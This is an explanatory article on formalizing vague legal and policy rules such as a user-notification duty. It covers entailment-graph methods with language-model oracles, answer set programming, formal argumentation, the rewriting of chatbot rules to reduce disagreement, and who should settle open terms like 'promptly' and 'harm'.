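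Where no such records exist, someone can write a candidate on purpose. The list of open points already contains a reading on which "reasonably practicable" means possible at proportionate cost. Neither D1 nor D2 contains it, so a person can copy D1 and add the missing condition:

```
(loss or injury) and practicable and not disproportionateCost  →  hours ≤ 24
```

The comparison with D1 now needs a new variable, and the solver returns a case it could not find before. In this case, an incident causes financial loss, the operator could reach users only by post, which would cost more than the service earns, and no notice goes out within 24 hours. The operator violates D1 but complies with the new candidate.

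## Compute which cases remain in dispute

Comparing D1 and D2 produces a list of cases on which they disagree. The list doesn't show which cases the rule settles whichever one is chosen, and it is little help to an operator who has to act before anyone has decided what "promptly" means. *Safe Autoformalization*, by Umut Acar and Eli Goldweber of Amazon Web Services, addresses both problems with a method that orders the candidates from strict to loose and sorts all possible cases into those that certainly comply with the rule, those that certainly violate it, and those still in dispute.

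### Formulas to enforce and formulas to rely on

Suppose the operator's engineers want software that raises an alarm when a notice is about to be late. They don't know the exact limit, but they can choose a formula that is sufficient for the rule, meaning that every case that satisfies the formula complies with the rule. Software that enforces a sufficient formula may raise needless alarms, but it never lets a violation pass.

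A shop that stores its customers' details with the operator has the opposite need. It needs a necessary formula, one that is true in every case that complies with the rule. The shop plans its own response to a leak on the assumption that the operator will obey the rule. If it expects a warning within 24 hours and the rule allows 72, its plan fails even though nobody has broken the rule.

The most useful formula for the operator is the loosest sufficient one, and for the shop it is the strictest necessary one. *Computing Strongest Necessary and Weakest Sufficient Conditions of First-Order Formulas* (Doherty, Łukaszewicz and Szałas, 2001) credits these notions to the computer scientist Fangzhen Lin.

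Lawyers call sufficient conditions safe harbors. Morse's *The Truth About Safe Harbors* (2025) explains that a safe harbor provides that particular facts comply with the law but doesn't settle whether other facts do. Texas Law's *Safe Harbors Aren’t Safe For All* (2025) gives the example of E-Verify, a US system for checking whether new employees may work. Being outside it doesn't make someone's work illegal, but they may have to prove the right to work in another way, perhaps with a green card. Morse warns that people outside a safe harbor can suffer because others treat their conduct as illegal, especially when intermediaries implement the rule.

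A sufficient formula can be misused in the same way. An operator can sensibly hold itself to 24 hours, but a regulator that fined everyone who took 30 hours might punish conduct that the rule allows. A case is certain to be a violation only if it fails a necessary formula.

### Ordering the candidates by strictness

One formula entails another if every case that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Neither D1 nor D2 entails the other. Two further candidates combine their parts:

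```
DS:  (loss or injury or distress) and practicable  →  hours ≤ 24
DL:  (loss or injury) and practicable              →  hours ≤ 72
```

DS is the strict choice on both points and DL the loose one. An operator that meets DS also meets D1 and D2, and an operator that meets either D1 or D2 also meets DL. Lines running down from stricter to looser candidates give what Acar and Goldweber call an entailment graph:

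```
        DS
       /  \
     D1    D2
       \  /
        DL
```

The solver builds the graph from the formulas alone, without the English rule or any guidance, so the graph can be reused when the guidance changes. Equivalent candidates share one node. The full graph also has a direct edge from DS to DL and two artificial candidates, False and True. False, which no case satisfies, is above the strictest candidates. True, which every case satisfies, is below the loosest.

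Each edge has a gap, consisting of the cases that the looser candidate allows and the stricter one forbids. Two formulas describe the gap between a stricter candidate u and a looser candidate v:

```
co-residual:  v and not u
residual:     v → u
```

The co-residual is true of exactly the cases in the gap. For DS and D2, these are the incidents with any of the three harms, practicable notice, and a delay of more than 24 and at most 72 hours. The residual excludes exactly those cases. Joining the co-residual to DS with "or" gives D2, and joining the residual to D2 with "and" gives DS.

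### Two searches through the graph

This stage introduces the English rule and its context, which is background such as definitions, guidance or facts about the setting. A language model reads both and answers yes-or-no questions about the gaps. Acar and Goldweber call this model the entailment oracle.

The downward search starts at False and looks for the loosest sufficient candidates. At each edge, it asks the oracle whether every case in the gap complies with the rule. If so, the search moves to the looser candidate, and if no edge passes, it stops. The oracle only has to judge the gap because any other case that the looser candidate allows also satisfies the stricter one, which the search has already accepted.

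The upward search starts at True and looks for the strictest necessary candidates. It checks whether the rule forbids every case in the gap and, if so, moves to the stricter candidate.

Either search can stop at several candidates that don't entail one another. An operator may then enforce any of the sufficient ones, so the method joins them with "or". The necessary ones all hold at once, so it joins those with "and". The cases in dispute satisfy the necessary formula but not the sufficient one:

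```
ambiguity residue = necessary and not sufficient and context
```

If no possible case satisfies this formula, the context has settled the rule.

### One security rule in two contexts

*Safe Autoformalization* illustrates the searches with the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." Its four candidates mention certificates that caller and service show each other, a signed token proving that the caller may make payments, a list of approved network addresses, and credentials of any kind:

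```
certificate and token     certificate and address list
                 \           /
                  certificate
                       |
                any credential
```

In one context, the service handles card payments on an open network where no address list can cover all legitimate callers. The card industry's security standard also requires proof of authorization specific to payments. The solver can rule out the address list by itself, since the fact about callers is available as a formula. The downward search stops at "certificate and token" because the oracle rejects dropping the token. The upward search moves from "any credential" to the same candidate because the oracle's answers show that the context requires both certificate and token. The gap closes, so the rule has one meaning in this context.

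In the other context, the service must have at least two independent layers of authentication. Both candidates at the top are now sufficient, and a certificate alone is not. The upward search stops at "certificate", because the context requires a second layer without naming it. The residue is:

```
certificate and not token and not address list
```

Either a token or an address list is acceptable as the second layer. The remaining question is whether some other second layer, such as a code from a hardware device, would also be acceptable.

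The formula also covers services that have certificates but no second layer. These clearly break the rule in this context. They remain in the residue because none of the candidates means "a certificate and any second layer", so the upward search cannot find one that excludes them.

### The residue of the notification rule

For the notification rule, we assume for now that guidance or agreement has settled everything except whether the limit is 24 or 72 hours and whether distress alone counts as harm. All four candidates share the settled meaning on every other point.

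The downward search reaches DS and has to stop there. The gap to D1 consists of incidents that cause only distress, with notice after more than 24 hours. The gap to D2 consists of notices sent between 24 and 72 hours. The rule doesn't establish that either group complies. The upward search stops at DL, because the rule doesn't clearly forbid notice of a financial loss after 48 hours, or notice of mere distress after 100. The residue is therefore DL and not DS, which works out as:

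```
practicable and (loss or injury) and 24 < hours ≤ 72
or
practicable and distress and not loss and not injury and hours > 24
```

This leaves open whether "promptly" means within 24 hours or within 72, and whether distress alone counts as harm. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) turn such differences between candidate programs into multiple-choice questions for the user.

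Of the 48 combinations of facts in the earlier comparison, 34 certainly comply, 6 certainly violate the rule, and 8 are in dispute. Comparing D1 with D2 directly found only seven of these eight. The eighth is an incident that causes only distress, with notice between 24 and 72 hours. D1 and D2 both accept it, but it violates the rule if distress counts and the limit is 24 hours, a combination that neither uses.

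Guidance shrinks the set of disputed cases. If it fixes the limit at 72 hours, every case in the gap between DS and D2 complies, and the downward search moves on to D2. It stops there because the gap between D2 and DL still contains incidents that caused only distress and where notice came after more than 72 hours, so only the question about distress remains.

| What guidance settles | Safe to enforce | Safe to rely on | Cases still in dispute |
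|---|---|---|---|
| Neither point | DS | DL | Loss or injury, notice after 24 to 72 hours; distress alone, notice after more than 24 |
| The limit is 72 hours | D2 | DL | Distress alone, notice after more than 72 hours |
| Distress counts as harm | DS | D2 | Any of the three harms, notice after 24 to 72 hours |
| Both of these | D2 | D2 | None |

The residue depends on which candidates are included. Suppose the guidance clearly fixes the limit at 48 hours. Some notices in the gap between 24 and 72 hours then comply and others don't, so the oracle has to answer no to both kinds of question, and the residue stays as large as it would be without guidance. Adding candidates with a 48-hour limit solves the problem. Acar and Goldweber prove that adding candidates or context can only shrink the residue, so a large residue sometimes indicates missing candidates rather than a vague rule.

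The points on which all four candidates agree also need checking. If "reasonably practicable" might mean "at proportionate cost", DL is no longer a necessary condition, because it demands notice within 72 hours whatever the cost, and a correct oracle would leave the upward search at True. If "harm" might include damage to reputation, DS is no longer a sufficient condition, and the downward search should stay at False. In either case, the method should report that it found no suitable formula. Comparing D1 with D2 would not reveal either problem.

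### How the method performed on cloud rules

Acar and Goldweber tested the method on security and safety rules for configuring AWS services. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten candidates for each of 64 rules. For 44 of the rules, all ten were equivalent, so the results concern the other 20. To find out what each rule allows, they deployed conforming and violating configurations, and an expert judged each method's choice against the outcome.

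Majority vote picked the largest group of equivalent candidates. Universal Self-Consistency had a language model choose the candidate most consistent with the rest. A chosen formula is "unsafe" if it lets a violation through.

| Method | Matches the expert's formula | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | Rejects every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
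| Universal Self-Consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Same oracle, no graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The graph method was thus safe in all 20 cases, while majority vote was unsafe in 25% and Universal Self-Consistency in 10%.

One rule requires logging for all methods (types of request) that a web interface accepts. Four of the ten candidates also accepted an interface with no methods configured, since it has nothing to log. Three required at least one method with logging. AWS treats the empty configuration as a violation, so the vote selected the unsafe reading. The graph method selected the strict reading, and its residue was exactly the configurations with no methods.

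The last row of the table is an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. Here the same oracle judged each candidate as a whole, without the graph. In three of the 20 cases it contradicted itself, accepting a loose candidate while rejecting a stricter one that entails it. The oracle evidently did better when judging one small difference between two formulas than when comparing a whole formula with a sentence.

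In a larger test, the researchers added altered versions of the 64 rules and asked the model for ten different formalizations of each. This produced 152 rules with competing candidates. Majority vote chose a formula looser than the oracle had approved for 23.7% of them, and Universal Self-Consistency did so for 22.4%. The graph method follows the oracle's approvals, so it can't fail this check. A language model therefore reviewed the graph method's choices separately, and the researchers inspected the 13 it flagged.

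All 13 were too loose. In three, the oracle had wrongly approved a weakening. In the other ten, no candidate was sufficient, but the software produced one anyway because it starts from the strictest candidates and assumes they are sufficient, without the check that the theory requires at that step. Acar and Goldweber count these ten as abstentions and describe the method as safe on "at least" 149 of the 152 rules. But nobody inspected the choices that the reviewing model passed, so 149 is a maximum, and at most 139 of the formulas that the software produced were safe.

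Adding the missing check may not be easy, because it requires judging whether a whole candidate is sufficient, and the oracle handled that kind of question badly in the ablation.

### What the guarantee rests on

Acar and Goldweber prove, with proofs checked in Lean, that the searches return only sufficient and necessary formulas if the oracle is sound, meaning it never answers yes when the correct answer is no. This guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the candidates. If the oracle wrongly answers no, the damage is smaller, because the search stops early and the operator enforces a stricter formula than it needs.

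The oracle is a language model, so its soundness is an assumption. The researchers tested it on the 20 cases, using the expert's formula as the meaning of the rule. Of the 30 questions to which the oracle had answered yes, the solver confirmed 22 and refuted one. The solver could not decide the other seven because they depended on facts available only in English. The oracle's five votes were unanimous on about 86% of questions, but a model can be consistently wrong. The same model wrote the candidates and reviewed the results, so one misreading could pass through every stage.

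Two of the three errors in the larger test came from a single rule that an encryption setting must be "ENABLED". The oracle also accepted "enabled", which doesn't turn encryption on. The third error is more like the problems in legal text. A rule about one way of supplying program code ended with "(Node.js and Python only)". The oracle silently resolved this to mean that the rule didn't apply to other programming languages, but that way of supplying code doesn't work for them. Acar and Goldweber acknowledge that the oracle's reading is defensible from the text.

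The solver can't use context stated only in ordinary language. Suppose the operator's system sends every notice within six hours. If someone adds this as the formula `hours ≤ 6`, the solver rules out every case in the residue, so this operator can ignore both open questions. If the fact appears only in an English manual, the solver can't determine whether the disputed cases are possible.

Formalizing some context would recreate the original problem. For example, guidance to notify users "while they can still protect themselves" bears on the meaning of "promptly", but someone would have to choose a reading of the guidance to formalize it. Acar and Goldweber leave such context in English for the oracle. The solver can then prove that nothing is in dispute only if both searches stop at the same candidate, because this makes the formula for the residue contradictory whatever the context is. This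 happened in 13 of the 20 cases, and the solver gave no verdict in the other seven.

### What "reasonable" would add

The tests used cloud-security properties, not legal rules. Engineers can deploy a configuration and see what happens, but no experiment shows whether a notice was "reasonably practicable". The graph is also harder to build for vague legal terms. A solver can order 24 hours and 72 hours, but it can't order `disproportionateCost` and `undueBurden` until someone states how they are related.

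The oracle's answers would also be harder to trust. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and about 250 people for the reasonable amount of something in 25 legal settings. The models' answers broadly tracked the human ones but varied much less. Nearly all the models answered that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a home, as if the law set a fixed number. Some typical answers also differed. The median answer for how long the government may detain an immigrant before removal was 90 days among models and 10 among people. The questions were short and gave no context, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models with detailed guidance might do better.

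An oracle with a similar bias about "promptly" could remove a question from the residue. The upward search checks with the oracle whether the rule forbids every notice of a loss or injury sent between 24 and 72 hours. If the oracle answers yes because 24 hours sounds normal, the necessary formula becomes D1 instead of DL. The residue then contains only distress-only incidents, and nobody learns that the deadline was unsettled. Taking five votes would not help if the model gives the same answer every time.

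Rewording a question may reveal more than repeating it. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested 14 open-weight models and GPT-4 on 138 insurance scenarios, such as whether a policy for car accessories covers a damaged navigation system. They asked each question in nine forms, for example with "no or yes" in place of "yes or no". Such small changes could reverse a model's conclusion, and the models' answers correlated at best moderately with those of ordinary readers.

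For a term like "reasonably practicable", it is therefore safer to accept a yes from the oracle only if it cites guidance or case law covering the whole gap. Otherwise the search should stop and leave the cases in the residue for a person to decide.

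## Decide who settles each open term, and when

The residue of the notification rule contains questions that no solver can answer, such as whether distress counts as harm. Somebody has to settle them, either when encoding the norm or when applying it to a case. The encoder can adopt a meaning that an authority has given, leave the question to a person in each case, leave it to a language model, compute with several readings at once, or have the norm rewritten to remove the question. One formalization can use different options for different terms.

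### Adopt a meaning from an authority

If a legislature, regulator or court has already defined a term, the encoder can copy that definition as an interpretive rule, in the same form as the rule that a bicycle is a vehicle. The encoder then doesn't have to defend a new reading.

*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) encodes Article 347 of the Chinese Criminal Law, on drug trafficking, with thresholds in grams. For methamphetamine, 10 to 50 grams leads to more than seven years in prison. Less than 10 grams leads to at most three years, or three to seven if the circumstances are serious. In one case, a man had sold 2 grams of methamphetamine and six "magu" tablets for 1,000 yuan. The program placed him in the lowest range, and the system proposed two years. The court had sentenced him to one year and two months.

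The gram thresholds settle what counts as a "small" quantity, but a weight can't determine whether circumstances are "serious." Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't fully capture deliberately ambiguous provisions.

Tax law has several layers of such definitions. *Law and Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) describes how officials refine US tax statutes through regulations, guidance, forms and filing instructions. The lower layers are more concrete but carry less legal authority. Han and colleagues started from the forms and instructions, which the tax authority writes for ordinary taxpayers and which need much less interpretation than the statute. Their system uses a language model to write one function for each computed cell of a form, and to rewrite any function whose results don't match those in a set of worked tax returns.

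With GPT-6, the finished program got every cell right on 51 other returns that accountants had prepared. GPT-6 with web search but no program got 66% of returns right. The test measures agreement with the forms as accountants fill them in, so if an instruction rests on a doubtful reading of the statute, the program uses the same reading and the test can't reveal it.

For the notification rule, suppose the regulator has published guidance that "promptly" means within 72 hours of discovering the incident. The encoder can adopt that definition, which settles both the deadline and when the clock starts. But the guidance must concern the same duty. The GDPR sets 72 hours for reporting a data breach to the regulator, but requires a company to inform the people affected "without undue delay", so it doesn't support a 72-hour limit on notifying users.

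### Ask a person in each case

A predicate that no rule defines, such as `reasonablyPracticable(X)` in D3, becomes a question for whoever is handling the incident.

Early legal expert systems could ask in this way or settle the term beforehand with an extra rule. Janeček and Sartor cite the British Nationality Act program by Sergot, Kowalski and their colleagues as an example of the extra-rule technique. Von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, recalls critics' objections that symbolic rules can't accommodate open texture and that the group had not consulted legal experts enough. Asking a qualified official about each open term partly answers both objections, because the official has the legal knowledge that the programmers lacked.

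A person can also consider facts that no encoder listed. For example, an operator may have postal addresses but no email addresses, or the police may have asked it to keep quiet for two days.

But two people may answer differently on the same facts, and the person answering may have an interest in the result. An operator that decides whether notice was practicable can excuse its own failure to give it. Yes-or-no questions also hide how close a case was. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite research on an automated assistant of the US tax authority that asks questions such as whether an expense was "necessary". Taxpayers may rely on its result and learn later that courts disagree, or that they were never entitled to the deduction.

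A better form asks for more than yes or no. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose this for legal tests with several factors. Their program requires the user to mark each factor as "supports", "opposes" or "neutral" and to justify the choice in writing. For "reasonably practicable", the factors could be the contact details the operator holds, the cost of reaching users, and how soon users need the warning. A supervisor or a court can then judge the justifications, which the program can't do.

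### Ask a language model one narrow question at a time

An online platform can't have a lawyer review thousands of posts a day. Von Cossel, who lists an affiliation with the Rulemapping Group, tested whether a language model can answer the open questions inside a fixed legal structure. In the Rulemapping method, a legal expert draws a norm as a tree whose branches combine yes-or-no questions with "and" and "or". The expert decides which questions a program can compute, such as whether a limitation period has expired, and which ones go to a language model. For each of these, the model gets a short text that the expert has prepared from court decisions and legal commentaries, and must answer yes or no. The program then combines the answers.

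The test case was the German ban on incitement to hatred, in section 130(1) of the Criminal Code. A simplified tree for its first variant is:

```
punishable       =  attack and disturbsPublicPeace and protectedTarget
attack           =  incitesHatred or callsForViolence
protectedTarget  =  listedGroup or sectionOfPopulation or memberOfEither
```

One post demanded that "German potatoes", a derogatory name for ethnic Germans, be wiped out. It calls for violence, and Germans are a national group, so two of the three conditions hold. Following a legal commentary, von Cossel holds that such a post isn't suited to disturbing the public peace, because the majority population faces no realistic threat of exclusion. The post is therefore not punishable under this provision. The outcome depends on how one question is read, and the tree lets a reader find that question.

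Von Cossel compared Rulemapping with two kinds of prompt. One gave the same legal guidance and steps in ordinary text, and the other only named the provision. The table gives each method's precision and recall in finding punishable posts.

| Model | Rulemapping, precision / recall | Guidance as text, precision / recall | No guidance, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.35 / 0.89 |
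| GPT-4o | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.37 / 0.91 |
| GPT-o1 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 / 0.91 | 0.37 / 0.93 | 0.28 / 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.75 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.94 | 0.34 / 0.95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.33 / 0.97 |

With a prompt alone, the models flagged nearly everything offensive. Most also flagged posts about Holocaust denial, which a different subsection of the law covers. Adding the legal guidance as text hardly helped, so the improvement seems to come from the decision tree, which has the model answer one question at a time. With the tree, three of the six models did well on both measures. GPT-5 mini missed 86% of the punishable posts, because one wrong "no" on a required condition is enough to clear a post.

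These figures cover only the 868 posts on which two lay annotators agreed. They exclude the 132 on which the annotators disagreed, where the law's open terms probably caused the most trouble. On a separate set of 102 posts labelled by a legal expert, precision fell to 0.62 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for Mistral Large, though only nine of those posts were punishable. All six models are older than current ones.

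A legal researcher spent about three hours on the preparation and another four to five hours refining it on some 50 test posts. If a court later clarifies "public peace", an expert only has to update the text attached to that question.

In the notification rule, a model could decide `causesHarm(X)` using an incident report and the regulator's past decisions, while the program computes the hours. Without those decisions, the model might treat any embarrassing incident as harmful, much as the models in the study treated offensive posts as criminal.

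Forcing a yes or no in a borderline case still makes a silent choice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content moderation procedure, presented by Dave Wilner, that looks for such cases. The model judges each case under several paraphrases of the policy, and if the verdicts differ, the case goes to the people who write the policy. The procedure misses borderline cases in which the model gives the same doubtful answer under every paraphrase.

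### Compute with several readings at once

A program can also keep several readings of a term through to the verdict. *XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) does this for parts of the Italian Criminal Code with answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which one program can have several solutions, called answer sets. A choice rule such as `1 {p; q} 2` requires at least one and at most two of p and q to be true, so it produces three answer sets: p alone, q alone, and both.

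In Italian law, whether a thief committed robbery or the lesser offence of theft by snatching can depend on how closely the stolen object adhered to the victim's body. There is no objective scale for adherence. Dovier and colleagues wrote a choice rule that gives one answer set for each of several levels. If a photograph then shows a gap between a handbag and its owner's waist, the user adds a constraint that removes the answer sets inconsistent with the photograph. Dovier and colleagues wrote the rules by hand, partly because ChatGPT had produced a rule about the thief's control of the object when asked to encode adherence.

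The notification rule, with the two open questions from the residue, looks like this:

```
1 { limit(24) ; limit(72) } 1.
1 { distress_counts ; distress_excluded } 1.

harm :- loss.
harm :- injury.
harm :- distress, distress_counts.
violated :- harm, practicable, hours(H), limit(L), H > L.
```

Each set of facts now has four answer sets, which correspond to DS, D1, D2 and DL. If a user lost money and notice was practicable but came after 100 hours, `violated` is true in all four. If it came after 30 hours, `violated` is true only in the two with the 24-hour limit. Dovier and colleagues suggest that a judge can accept a conclusion that holds in every answer set, and should look more closely at one that holds in only some. If the regulator later settles on 72 hours, adding the line `:- limit(24).` removes the two answer sets with the shorter limit.

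The number of answer sets grows quickly. With two readings for each of its seven open points, the notification rule could have up to 128. The choice rule also treats all readings equally, even if one is much better supported.

Sometimes the law contains both readings of a term. Dovier and colleagues found that Italian courts have disagreed on whether neck pain is an illness, which matters for the offence of causing personal injury. A court in Bari ruled in 2022 that it is mere pain, while Italy's highest criminal court ruled in 2008 that it is an illness. Under one legal maxim, the more recent ruling prevails, and under another, the higher court's does. Their program therefore adds a `contradiction` predicate to its output and leaves the user to resolve the conflict.

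Formal argumentation also keeps the reasons for each reading. Janeček and Sartor illustrate this with Tom's bicycle. The park officer argues that "vehicle" covers bicycles because this fits ordinary language. Tom's side argues that it excludes children's bicycles because this fits the rule's purpose, since families can enjoy the park and the bicycle endangers nobody. An argument is "in" if no "in" argument attacks it, and an argument can attack only arguments that are no stronger than itself. If the argument from purpose is stronger, it is in and the officer's is out, so the officer has failed to show that Tom's bicycle is a vehicle.

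If the two arguments are equally strong, each attacks the other. The definition then allows two outcomes, one in which the officer's argument is accepted and one in which Tom's is, so both readings remain open. The verdict therefore depends on who ranks the arguments. The system can include a further argument that purpose usually outweighs ordinary language, but somebody has to make and defend it.

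The ordinary meaning of "harm" favours counting distress. If a notice is meant to let users protect themselves, that purpose could justify separating two kinds of distress. Someone whose private messages have leaked can warn their family, but someone annoyed by a brief outage can do nothing with a notice. Neither D1 nor D2 includes this distinction.

### Rewrite the norm or restrict how people read it

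Whoever has authority over a norm can remove an open term or prescribe how to interpret it. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested both methods on rules for chatbots. They adapted 56 rules, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity," from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic published for its model Claude. Language models then judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with the rules.

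To measure disagreement about a conversation, He and colleagues use entropy. If a share p of the interpreters answers yes and the rest answer no, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if they split evenly. With twelve interpreters, three dissenters give 0.81 and four give 0.92.

He et al. used five open-weight models as interpreters in their experiment on restricting interpretation. On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. They took the five most disputed rules and 5,000 conversations, and told all the models to follow the same interpretive strategy. The twelve strategies were a narrow one that parallels textualism, a broad one that follows the rule's purpose, and ten based on canons that judges use. The prompt without any strategy produced the highest or nearly the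 highest entropy on all five rules. How much the strategies helped depended on the rule, and only a few helped with "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

Permitting fewer strategies can increase entropy, although He et al. reason that it can't. If ten of twelve strategies lead to yes and two to no, the entropy is 0.65, but permitting only one strategy from each side raises it to 1. A drafter who restricts interpretation should therefore test the restriction on cases.

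In the rewriting experiment, one model judged the conversations under each of the twelve strategies, so it served as twelve interpreters. A smaller model proposed new wordings. He and colleagues selected those that lowered entropy, and one version of the method also rewarded staying close to the original text. They then tested the result on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
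|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, family and property rights | Not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Not contain content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
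| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

For each of these revisions, most of seven human annotators found no substantial shift in meaning. But the first three turn a duty to do something into a duty to refrain. A soup recipe doesn't oppose torture, so a strict interpreter could say that it breaks the original rule, but it clearly doesn't break the revised rule, which only forbids promoting torture. Much of the measured disagreement may have concerned ordinary conversations like this, and the revision settled them by requiring less of the chatbot.

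A low average can also hide disputes. An average entropy of 0.016 over 5,000 conversations could mean an even split on 80 of them and agreement on the rest. He et al. state their goal as minimizing disagreement in the worst case, but their experiments minimize the average. They also acknowledge that a consistent rule may not be the one its author intended. For example, "Notify all users within one minute of any incident" would score close to 0 even if its author meant something else.

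In the notification rule, replacing "promptly" with "within 72 hours of discovery" settles both how long the deadline is and when it starts. The rule's author can make that change, but a contractor who formalizes someone else's rule can only suggest it.

### The dispute over discretion

Many norms are vague on purpose. He et al. note that vague wording helps legislators agree on a text and leaves room for unforeseen circumstances. On this view, an encoder who fixes the meaning removes flexibility that the norm was meant to have. Janeček and Sartor describe this as a transfer of interpretive power from the officer to the knowledge engineer.

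Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that judges and legislators have to justify their interpretations in public, and others can contest or appeal them. When a language model picks one meaning, no identifiable person has made the choice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore object to He and colleagues treating disagreement as a fault to remove. If models disagree in over 85% of conversations about what serves humanity's benefit, the rule has delegated a moral choice on which reasonable people differ. Agreement among the models would be even more troubling, because it would suggest that only one reading exists.

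A fixed limit can also weaken the duty. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin's argument that some uncertainty in traffic rules keeps drivers attentive to the people around them. An operator with a 72-hour limit has little reason to write to users on the first day, even when they could still cancel their stolen cards. The Supreme Court avoided this problem in the Riverside case by allowing detainees to show that a decision within 48 hours still came too late.

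The other side starts from the people subject to the norm, who need to know in advance what it requires and have a claim to the same treatment as others in the same position. American courts can strike down a criminal statute as void for vagueness if it gives too little guidance or invites arbitrary enforcement. According to He and colleagues, vague rules can work where courts review how officials apply them, but no such court reviews a language model that applies a rule to millions of conversations, so they see more reason to reduce ambiguity there.

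Heydari and Leowald also argue that a program can check the structure of reasoning about open terms. Their example is a five-factor test for whether Congress may regulate an activity because of its effect on commerce between US states. Whether an activity is "economic in nature" remains a judgement, but a program can check that the analysis covers all five factors in the right order and contains no contradiction. They have proposed such a system but not yet compared it with others.

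Such checks can also contain a choice of meaning. Heydari and Leowald's program treats a "no" on the economic factor as final, so the regulation fails whatever the other factors show. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), one of the cases behind the test, the Supreme Court wrote that it did not need to adopt a categorical rule against adding up the effects of noneconomic activity. The program would reject an argument that the Court left open.

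#### Testing both positions on Tom's bicycle

If the engineer has encoded every bicycle as a vehicle, Tom's parents can find out before they leave home that he has to stay out, and every other child gets the same answer. They also get a bad answer, since Tom threatens nobody in the park. The engineer could add a stronger rule:

```
r2: bicycle(X)       ⇒ vehicle(X)
r3: childsBicycle(X) ⇒ -vehicle(X)        (r3 beats r2)
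```

This keeps the advance notice and lets Tom in, but it creates a new open term, since a twelve-year-old may ride a full-size bicycle. The decision to exempt children belongs to the park authority, which may have had collisions with children in mind.

If the engineer lets the officer decide what "vehicle" means, Tom probably gets in. His sister may meet a stricter officer the next day, and the family can't know beforehand which officer will be on duty.

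Heydari and Leowald draw on the philosopher John Horty's theory of precedent, which lies between these two arrangements. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle, because the danger from its motor and speed outweighs its recreational use. A later court has to classify a motorized scooter the same way, since the same reasons apply. It may not classify a child's tricycle as a vehicle, because the tricycle is only recreational and slow. An ambulance involves a reason that no court has weighed, so the court may decide either way, and its decision binds later courts. Each decision narrows the range of open cases without anyone having to define "vehicle".

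Tom's small bicycle is close to the tricycle, so on this theory he probably gets in. John's racing bike is harder because it can reach dangerous speeds but has no motor, and the moped ruling relied on both. A person still has to decide whether dangerous speed alone is enough to keep him out.

Janeček and Sartor also asked ChatGPT how to interpret the ban. It gave several readings depending on the rule's purpose, so a model can offer more than one meaning for an open term when the question leaves room for it. For a visitor who wanted the "safe, most defensible" reading, it recommended assuming that children's bicycles are banned. This is sensible advice for Tom's parents, but an automatic gate built on it would turn away children whom many parks tolerate. Janeček and Sartor reject letting a model fine Tom based on its own interpretation unless a person checks it.

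The example supports each side only in part. A fixed rule works for racing bikes and mopeds because those cases are common and similar, but an officer should be able to make an exception for a child and give a reason. The argument about interpretive power is strongest where the encoder doesn't allow such exceptions.

### Choose by authority, frequency, stakes and reversibility

The encoder first looks for an existing definition, because a binding one leaves nothing to decide. If the definition comes from a less authoritative source, such as the instructions on a form, the encoder can use it provisionally and check whether a court has disagreed.

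The more often a question arises, the more preparation is worthwhile. Von Cossel's tree took about eight hours to build, which is little for a platform with thousands of posts a day. An operator with three incidents a year is better off having a person think about each one.

When the stakes are high, a person should decide the close cases. If the volume is also high, the methods can be used in sequence. Von Cossel suggests using a simple prompt to catch nearly all suspect posts, then Rulemapping to remove false alarms, and finally an expert to review what is left. The choice should also take into account the harm each kind of error does. In the notification system, an unnecessary message annoys users, but a missing one can cost them their savings, so the system should send doubtful cases to a person rather than drop them.

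A choice that would be hard to reverse should cover as little as possible. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that an early reading of a term can become the default once documents and routines depend on it. They point to judges who decide only the dispute before them and leave the wider question for later. An encoder can do the same with an incomplete definition:

```
if financialLoss(X) or injury(X):   harm
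otherwise:                          ask a person
```

D1 contains only the first line. Adding the second line lets the clear cases run automatically, and over time, the answers in other cases show which kinds of harm deserve their own rule.

For the notification rule, the criteria lead to the following division, assuming that no regulator has defined any of the terms:

| Open point | Who settles it, and when | Main reason |
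|---|---|---|
| "promptly" | The rule's author, once, as an outer limit with a duty not to delay needlessly | Every incident raises it, and staff need to know the limit beforehand |
| Start of the clock | The rule's author, once | It affects every deadline and is easy to state |
| "harm" | The encoder for financial loss and injury, a person for other cases | The clear cases are common, and nobody can list the rest |
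| "affected" | The encoder for account holders, a person for others whose data leaked | Missing someone may leave them exposed |
| "incident" | The encoder for security breaches, a person for technical faults | Faults differ widely |
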